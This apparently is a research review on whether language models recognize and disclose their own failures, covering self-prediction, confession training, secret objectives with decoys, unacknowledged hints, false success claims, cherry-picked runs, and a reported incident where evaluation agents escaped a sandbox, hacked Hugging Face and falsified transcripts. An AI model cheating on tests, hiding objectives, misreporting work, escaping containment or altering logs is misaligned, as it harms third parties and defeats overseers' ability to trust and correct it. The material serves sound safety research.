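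Models can predict some of their own failures, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because other models can predict them about as well. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each to predict whether its own answers to exam questions would be correct. They scored 77.6 and 78.2 percent, and each predicted the other's results about as well as its own. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the correct answers. A model with only 8 billion parameters, trained on the records of eight models, predicted Llama3-70B's results better than Llama's own confidence did.

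Comparisons of this kind may still miss some private information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity as it read a question, to predict whether its answer would be right. Classifiers that used another model's activity usually predicted this equally well. But the models were both right or both wrong on 75 to 80 percent of questions, so a signal that predicted one model's result would often predict the other's. On the remaining questions, classifiers that used the model's own activity did about 5 percent better for factual recall and no better for mathematics. Most of these models were small, and a classifier can detect a signal that the model never puts into words.

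### Describing a tendency acquired in training

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models toward tendencies such as making risky choices and found that the models could describe these tendencies when asked. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports a similar result for models that became broadly harmful after narrow training. Models trained on harmful trivia answers rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 on average, against 0.36 for models trained on harmful code, and these ratings correlated strongly with how harmful the models actually were. Training can therefore change a model's description of itself along with its behavior. But a developer who had tested these models would already know which were harmful.

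Training can also change a model's behavior without making the model able to describe it accurately. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to avoid certain ingredients when suggesting dishes. Compliance rose from 4 to 90 percent, but the number of constraints the model listed when asked fell from an average of 0.48 out of five to 0.16. Its verbal reports were still better than a classifier reading its internal states at predicting which ingredients it would avoid. The paper concludes that the model had trouble listing its constraints but had not lost all access to them. A developer might therefore learn more by asking specific questions than by asking the model to report everything.

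Extra training can bring out some of this information. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small set of added weights that researchers train on many models with known, implanted behaviors and then attach to a new model. With the adapter, 50 of 56 test models reported their hidden behavior at least some of the time, even though their makers had trained them not to admit it. However, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) applied the method to eight other models, seven of which had a hidden behavior, and the rate of correct reports ranged from 0.00 to 1.00. If a model doesn't report a behavior under this method, it may lack the information, or the adapter may just have failed to bring it out.

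*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the largest comparison with outside predictors. The researchers tested 12 models, some of them the same system with and without step-by-step reasoning, on nine behaviors such as lying under pressure and breaking company policy. Each test covered many situations; one measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school subject. The researchers then correlated the measured rates with several kinds of prediction.

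| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
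| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The outside model interpreted a model's record better than that model did. Asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking the model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar infer that models mostly describe a typical AI assistant, perhaps one learned from text about such assistants. This was also true of the more advanced models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

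On some tests, all the models struggled with the same subjects, so there was little private information to find. On others, the models differed a great deal, but self-prediction was still weak. Self-prediction added a little to what could be predicted from other models' behavior, so the results do not rule out some self-knowledge.

The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that, on tests where a high rate was harmful, they gave estimates 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A sender concealing its failures would produce this pattern, but so would a model that had learned to describe assistants like itself favorably. Blandfort and Pawar say their experiments cannot fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

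They also trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models became better at predicting the behavior in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. In the patching loop, a developer who trained a system to describe its failures would have to test it again to see whether the description still applied.

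Two other comparisons disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behavior more than did an explanation from an outside model that had given the same answer. This held in every model family, even when the outside model was stronger. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may have better access to how it handles a single prompt than to how often it does something across many situations. This could explain some of the disagreement, but the first study also concerned single prompts.

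A model's stated choices can be a poor guide to what it will do. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 200 written dilemmas each that offered an improper shortcut. They then gave the models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass every test. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never chose a shortcut in the dilemmas. On the programming tasks, the two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120. A developer who read only the dilemma answers could not have told GPT-5.6 Sol apart from the two Claude models, which in a disclosure game is called pooling.

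### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Research on introspection tests whether a model's statements about its internal processing depend on that processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity associated with a word such as "dust". He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey stresses that failure remains the normal result.

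In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the most favorable point in the network, Qwen3-235B detected the injection in 54 percent of trials with coherent answers, but it did not name the right concept in more than 14 percent at any point. Three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". They think the models register that something unusual has happened and then make up what it was.

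In trials where the models denied noticing anything, the odds of "yes" against "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, and later layers reduced them again. A denial therefore does not prove that no part of the model registered the injection, although the later layers may reduce the odds without any aim of hiding it.

An injected concept is very different from a programming error, so these rates are weak evidence about p for real failures. But if systems notice failures the way they notice injected concepts, they could correctly report a problem and invent its cause. Asking for a failing input gives some protection, because the developer can run the input even if the explanation is wrong.

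Self-reports can also change for irrelevant reasons. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), describing a tool as offering relief shifted the models' reports about themselves, even though the wording had no bearing on the task. Gemini's and Grok's reports still shifted when researchers explicitly told the models to ignore such language and report only on the outcome of the task.

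### Recognizing a broken rule

Models do much better when they judge a particular action. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) pressured agents to meet performance targets and later asked the same models to judge what they had done. Of the 11 models that had misbehaved, seven recognized at least 82 percent of their misaligned runs as unethical. Grok-4.20 recognized 46 of 49, and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 22 of 23.

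This measure counts only misaligned runs, so a judge that labeled every run misaligned would score 100 percent. It also tests whether a model can recognize a violation when asked to assess a record, which is easier than noticing one unprompted. An outside model could read the same record, so the system's advantage here may come mainly from having been present during the run, and a developer who keeps full logs could remove much of it.

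Ozer and Nti examined whether models recognize that they are cheating while they do it. Five of their seven models cheated, in 467 attempts altogether. Two models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then judged the reasoning that accompanied each attempt. 103 of the attempts GPT-5.6 Sol judged were its own. Both judges agreed that the reasoning showed awareness of the conflict between the test and the specification in 454 cases, or 97 percent. This analysis was exploratory, and no human checked the judges' coding.

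However, an agent may see a conflict without regarding its solution as a violation. The agents called their approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in their reasoning in only 34 percent of the attempts. The instructions were also ambiguous, since they told the agent to follow the specification but said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added a statement that the specification took priority, none of the models cheated in 280 further attempts. Some of the earlier cheating may therefore have been a choice between two conflicting instructions.

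### Why silence remains ambiguous

These results suggest that p varies widely with the kind of failure. It may be close to 1 when an agent has knowingly written code to fit a faulty test, and much lower when its patch contains an error it has not noticed. A developer who uses one average value for both will be too trusting in the first case and too suspicious in the second.

Suppose testers find 100 failures, of which a system has reported 28. The system may recognize only those 28, or it may recognize all 100 and hide 72. The developer sees the same reports in both cases, but the first system needs better ways to check its work and the second needs different incentives. The wording of a report can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), gpt-oss-120b described its action without calling it a violation in 9 of 20 reports on rule-breaking. It may have failed to recognize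 the rule, or it may have chosen neutral words.

To see when this doubt matters most, suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of having a certain failure and never reports failures it does not have. An honest system reports the failure whenever it recognizes it, and a concealing one never does. The table gives the chance that the failure exists when the system reports nothing, using 28 and 97 percent from the experiments above as illustrative recognition rates.

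| Chance of recognizing the failure | Honest system | Concealing system | Equally likely to be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 42% | 50% | 46% |
| 97% | 3% | 50% | 34% |

A developer can infer little from a system's silence about a failure if the system is poor at recognizing its own failures, even if it is honest. With good self-knowledge, an honest system's silence is strong evidence that the failure is absent, but that evidence is much weaker if the developer doubts the system's honesty. Improving self-knowledge therefore helps the developer much less without a way to find out whether the system reports the failures it recognizes.

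To test whether a system knew about failures it did not report, a developer could show it the records in a separate session and ask it to judge them. If the system sees nothing wrong, ignorance becomes more likely, although a system concealing its failures could give the same answer. If it recognizes the failures immediately, the developer learns only that it could have recognized them, because a pointed question about a finished record may reveal a problem the system missed while working. Asking an outside model of similar ability to review the same records would show how hard the failures were to notice.

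## Experiments and case reports on whether language models disclose their failures

A model that recognizes a failure may still leave it out of its report. Researchers can test for this by giving a model something to hide, or arranging for it to fail, and then comparing its report with what they know happened.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can mislead. Fabrication is producing false content, omission is failing to provide relevant true information, and pragmatic distortion is misleading people with true statements through framing or selective emphasis. Omission corresponds to concealment in a disclosure game, and selective emphasis is close to selection. The game excludes fabrication because the developer can check the evidence. Experiments often measure a mixture of these. A model with a secret objective might deny having it, which is fabrication,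 or never mention it, which is omission. A developer who checks every statement in the model's report will catch only the denial.

### Training a model to confess

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to admit small mistakes will also admit to a secret task. They took 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects and turned each into two short conversations, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers falsely. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the false answers, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them. On new questions, the trained model answered falsely 39 percent of the time and was right about whether its answers were true 96 percent of the time.

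The real test used four much longer tasks, each with an open objective and a secret one. In one, the model booked flights for conference visitors and secretly chose only American Airlines, although this cost far more. In another, it organized a day trip and shared a user's location with an outside email address. In the other two, it worked as a tutor while trying to get the user's email address or send a suspicious link. The model's instructions described the secret objective and required the model to keep it confidential. In control runs, the model had only the open objective.

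Afterward, the researchers asked the model to choose between stating that it was trying to complete a secret objective and stating that it was not. For each task, they questioned it ten times about each of 20 runs with a secret objective and 20 without. They scored the answers with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of secret objectives that the model confessed with the share of its confessions that were true. The original GPT-4.1 never confessed and scored 0. The trained model averaged 0.98 and confessed falsely in at most 1 percent of control interrogations.

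A confession by itself is cheap talk, since any model can say it has a secret objective. It is more useful when it includes details the developer can check, such as the outside email address, which should appear in the logs. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least half of the ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task, and the original model revealed none. The original still revealed none when the researchers inserted an earlier reply in which it seemed to have already confessed. Another model, which the researchers had read the runs for suspicious behavior, detected none in three of the four tasks, though they had chosen objectives to be hard to spot.

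Li and colleagues then gave the model a decoy, an innocent second objective that it could mention under questioning to explain its behavior. The trained model revealed as many true details as before in three of the four tasks, and mentioned the decoy in 10 to 32 percent of interrogations.

Decoys worked better against a different method of questioning, in which the researchers wrote the start of Claude Sonnet 4's reply, using words such as "My secret objective is". Without a decoy, the model revealed every detail in every task. With one, it mentioned the decoy in nearly every interrogation, and the share of true details fell by 40 to 48 percent in three tasks. A developer who forces a system to confess may therefore get a confession to the decoy instead of its real objective.

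### How far the honesty carried over

Training a model to admit factual errors carried over to questions about its secret objectives, whether it had been transparent, and whether it had followed its guidelines. It carried over less well to questions about harm, perhaps partly because some of the secret objectives, like booking expensive flights, were undesirable but not obviously harmful.

The effect depended on the model making the mistakes itself. When Li and colleagues supplied the false answers and trained the model only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its secret objective in any task.

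The effect also depended on what the model believed. In another version, the researchers used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the effect disappeared when they trained the model to say that this answer was false, which was correct but contrary to what it apparently believed. Much of the effect returned when they trained it to say that the answer was true.

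In the patching loop, a developer might train a system to admit every failure that testing reveals, including failures the system did not recognize. In those cases, the system would learn to give the answer the developer wants rather than report what it believes, which may not make it more honest about anything else.

The training changed what the model reported, but the model still completed its secret objectives about as often as before. When the developer's and user's instructions conflicted, it followed the developer's 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. The drop complicates the result because confessing meant disobeying an instruction to keep the objective secret. Li and colleagues think reduced obedience contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause.

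A developer could avoid these side effects by leaving the working system unchanged and questioning a separately trained copy about its runs. In the experiment, the copy was slightly worse at detecting a secret objective and considerably worse at giving details, and it was no longer robust to decoys in all tasks. It still did much better than the original model.

In all of these tests, the secret objective was written in the model's instructions. Li and colleagues warn that the results might not apply to an objective acquired in training, which a model could pursue without being able to describe it. Researchers at Anthropic created such an objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues report that the Anthropic researchers trained a model with a reward it could exploit, then judged auditing techniques by how well they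 helped diagnose the resulting misalignment. Writing the start of the model's replies for it recovered only partial hints of the objective.

### Hints that change an answer

Researchers can also test disclosure by planting the reason for an answer instead of an objective. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning before the answer mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

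Young repeated the experiment with 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer, and found 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, as measured by two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, a keyword search was used for the clear cases, and a panel of three other models judged the rest. The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

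| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

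The overall rate was 70 percent by the first method and 83 percent by the second. The two methods' results differed most for expert opinion, probably because the keyword search counted any mention of the expert, even if the reasoning then gave other grounds for the answer. By the first method, rates for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 percent, and model size explained little of the difference.

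These rates are much higher than those Chen and colleagues found, but this doesn't show that models have become more open. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, for which Young found a rate of 75 percent and Chen and colleagues found 39. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model.

By the first method, models acknowledged the stolen answer and the grader most often, though these are the hints they should have acknowledged least if they were hiding whatever looked worst. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. These results look more like a tendency to comment on what is odd or suspicious than to conceal it. If so, a developer would learn least about influences that seem ordinary to the system.

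Young also compared how often the reasoning and the final answer mentioned the hint, using only keywords to detect mentions. On average, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned it, but only 28.6 percent of the answers did. The figures were 93 and 0 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, and 99 and 80 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one answer, not to list what had influenced them, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. To show concealment, an experimenter would have to ask about the influence directly, as Li and colleagues did with secret objectives. Even so, a developer who reads only the answers will miss a great deal that appears in the reasoning.

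### Reports after a visible failure

In the hint experiments, a model might not realize that a hint has changed its answer. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removed most of this doubt by showing models an explicit error. The paper used 100 written tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test run had crashed. The model saw the user's request and the error, then wrote its reply. The table gives the averages for six models under three sets of instructions.

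| Instructions | Falsely claimed success | Invented details | Gave a useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also make no unsupported claims and disclose limitations | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in four fields: status, evidence, limitation, next action | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

With the basic instructions, newer models also falsely claimed success, Claude Sonnet 5 in 34 percent of replies and GPT-5.6 Terra in 25 percent. With the four fields, these rates fell to 0 and 2 percent.

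Most of the false claims came from tasks in which the user pushed for them. In the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested first, the rate of false claims with the basic instructions was 85 percent when the user demanded a choice between fixed options. The rate was also high when the user wanted the failure concealed, but close to zero when the request was neutral or urgent. Because the tasks also differed in content, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the wording. Still, it suggests that these models usually acknowledge a failure they can see unless the user pushes them toward another answer.

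The four fields resemble the reporting form discussed earlier, which may do little to make readers more suspicious. This experiment suggests that such a form can change what a trained system writes without further training. But the third set of instructions differed from the others in wording and rules as well as format, so Zhu and colleagues cannot tell which change mattered. Since every task contained a failure, they also do not know whether the form would lead models to report limitations that do not exist.

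Agents doing longer work often get no explicit error. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) examined coding agents that had to keep building on their own code. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. It did the same in 73 percent of successful steps. If half of all steps succeed, a report of this kind raises the chance of success only from 50 to 58 percent:

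0.73 / (0.73 + 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

The two Claude models reported a gap in 68 and 52 percent of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37 percent. The agents probably had not detected many of the failures they left unreported, since they typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. They had time to look further, as the median failed step for six of the models left 77 to 93 minutes of its time budget unused.

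A survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), describes a more extreme case from the EviBound study. A research agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of the claims passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed when the system had to verify results before it could claim success. Eight tasks are too few to estimate how common this is, but the remedy does not depend on whether the agent knew its claims were wrong.

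### Agents that report their best runs

Research agents can mislead readers with real results. In InnovationEval, a 2026 study by Owen, agents carried out many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the selection that fell outside the task's scope.

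This is selection from a pool whose size the reader does not know. Suppose an agent repeats the same training run 20 times, and the scores vary only by chance, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best score will, on average, be almost 1.9 points above the mean. A reader who thinks there was only one run will mistake that difference for an improvement, and rerunning the experiment once will usually give a lower score. The developer can correct for the selection by keeping a log of every run.

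Misleading numbers can come from mistakes as well as deliberate selection. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied 135 papers that nine agents had written about fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the papers had passed an earlier automated integrity review. The researchers checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers without proper support appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. An agent may have picked such a number because it looked better, or may have copied the wrong one by mistake.

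A developer who checks only whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87 to 95 percent of these misattributed numbers. To catch them, the developer has to establish which run produced each number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this, and human reviewers agreed with it on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But the reviewers could also trace most of the claims it did not certify, so treating every uncertified number as false would mostly penalize honest reports.

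Other evidence is more favorable to the agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) presents two case studies in which researchers reviewed the agents' raw outputs and all their committed code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data to reach a more attractive conclusion. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favor of negative results. Seven of 11 people had expected the agent to cherry-pick or otherwise manipulate its results. Some collaborators, however, argued that settling on a negative result too early was similar to reward hacking, or getting a high score in an unintended way.

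The two case studies suggest that selective reporting depends on the task, though two cases are too few to show that it is rare. An agent that has to show an improvement gains from reporting its best run, while an agent writing a paper can complete its task even if the result is negative.

### Failures that nobody planted

These studies can measure omission because the researchers know what a complete report would contain. Li and colleagues knew the secret objective, Young inserted the hints, and Zhu and colleagues wrote the error messages. In the studies of coding and research agents, researchers get this knowledge from tests and logs. A developer looking for unknown failures has nothing to compare the report with.

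The success rate in such an experiment applies to other failures only if the system reports them equally often. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden objective and never confesses falsely. If questioning reveals 98 percent of hidden objectives, a denial lowers the chance to about 0.2 percent. If questioning reveals only 30 percent of objectives acquired in training, a denial lowers it only to about 7 percent. The developer can measure the first rate by writing objectives into prompts, but cannot infer the second rate from it.

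Developers can also use planted failures in a capture-recapture estimate of how many other failures a system has. Suppose a developer trains 20 failures into a system, which then reports 18 of them along with 27 others. If the system reports unplanted failures at the same 90 percent rate, it has 30 of them and has left out three. If it reports planted failures at twice the rate of unplanted ones, it has 60 unplanted failures and has left out 33. The developer can't tell which is true from the report alone, because it is the same in both cases.

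The error could go in either direction. Planted facts may be easier to report than real failures because they appear in the prompt or because testers can only plant what they have thought of. But Li and colleagues told their model to keep its objective secret, and most real failures come with no such instruction.

### How OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack

Real incidents involve failures that nobody planted, although the public hears only about those that someone discovers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

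| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' role |

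OpenAI therefore connected the break-in to its own investigation nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how this happened. On July 16, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On July 20, it asked for help revoking Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident.

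The decisive information came from OpenAI's monitoring and from the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI had already found the credentials, so it might have made the connection without Hugging Face, but probably later.

OpenAI had also received earlier signs of trouble. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using a message board. On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut it down and added restrictions, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7.

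According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. In these cases, the developer had evidence it could verify but did not draw the right conclusion from it. Better disclosure by the agents might have helped, but only if someone had acted on it.

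In this incident, as in Milgrom's model of selection, the limit K was how much the receiver could absorb. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. The investigators had roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on other AI agents to analyze them, although they describe these analysis agents as often unreliable.

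METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI discovered the incident or investigated it. The dates above therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's own account.

### Altered records and similar incidents

The METR investigation also bears on two assumptions of the disclosure game. The first is that the sender adjusts to the receiver it expects. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and looked for other ways to get a passing score. They had inferred from a published paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached the answer, so they researched ways to alter the transcripts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents were adapting to a receiver that did not exist.

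In this setting, agents reasoned about what a reader would look for and tried to change what that reader would see. This is some evidence that a system's disclosure does not always follow a fixed habit from training. But the agents were trying to satisfy a scorer, so this does not show that they would have hidden the attack from a developer who asked about it.

The other assumption is that the sender cannot forge evidence. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A log that the system can change is not verifiable evidence, so the developer has to either keep its records where the system cannot reach them or reproduce the events they describe.

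In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What the agents would have reported if asked

These incidents do not show what the systems would have reported if someone had asked them. OpenAI learned of the attack through its monitoring and its contact with Hugging Face, not by questioning the agents. METR's transcripts show that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so some of them had information they could have disclosed if asked.

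In an earlier case, reported in *The Economic Times* in 2025 and cited by Li and colleagues, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live company database and then lied about it when the user questioned it. One case is little evidence of how often this happens. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, how much was revealed depended heavily on the model. When told to keep its objective secret, the original GPT-4.1 revealed nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40 percent of the details without any special technique.

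The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved in an incident and reproduce their behavior in similar situations. With that access, investigators could question the agents during and after each run and compare the answers with logs that the agents could not alter. This would test how systems report a failure that nobody planted, although by then the investigators would know what to ask about.
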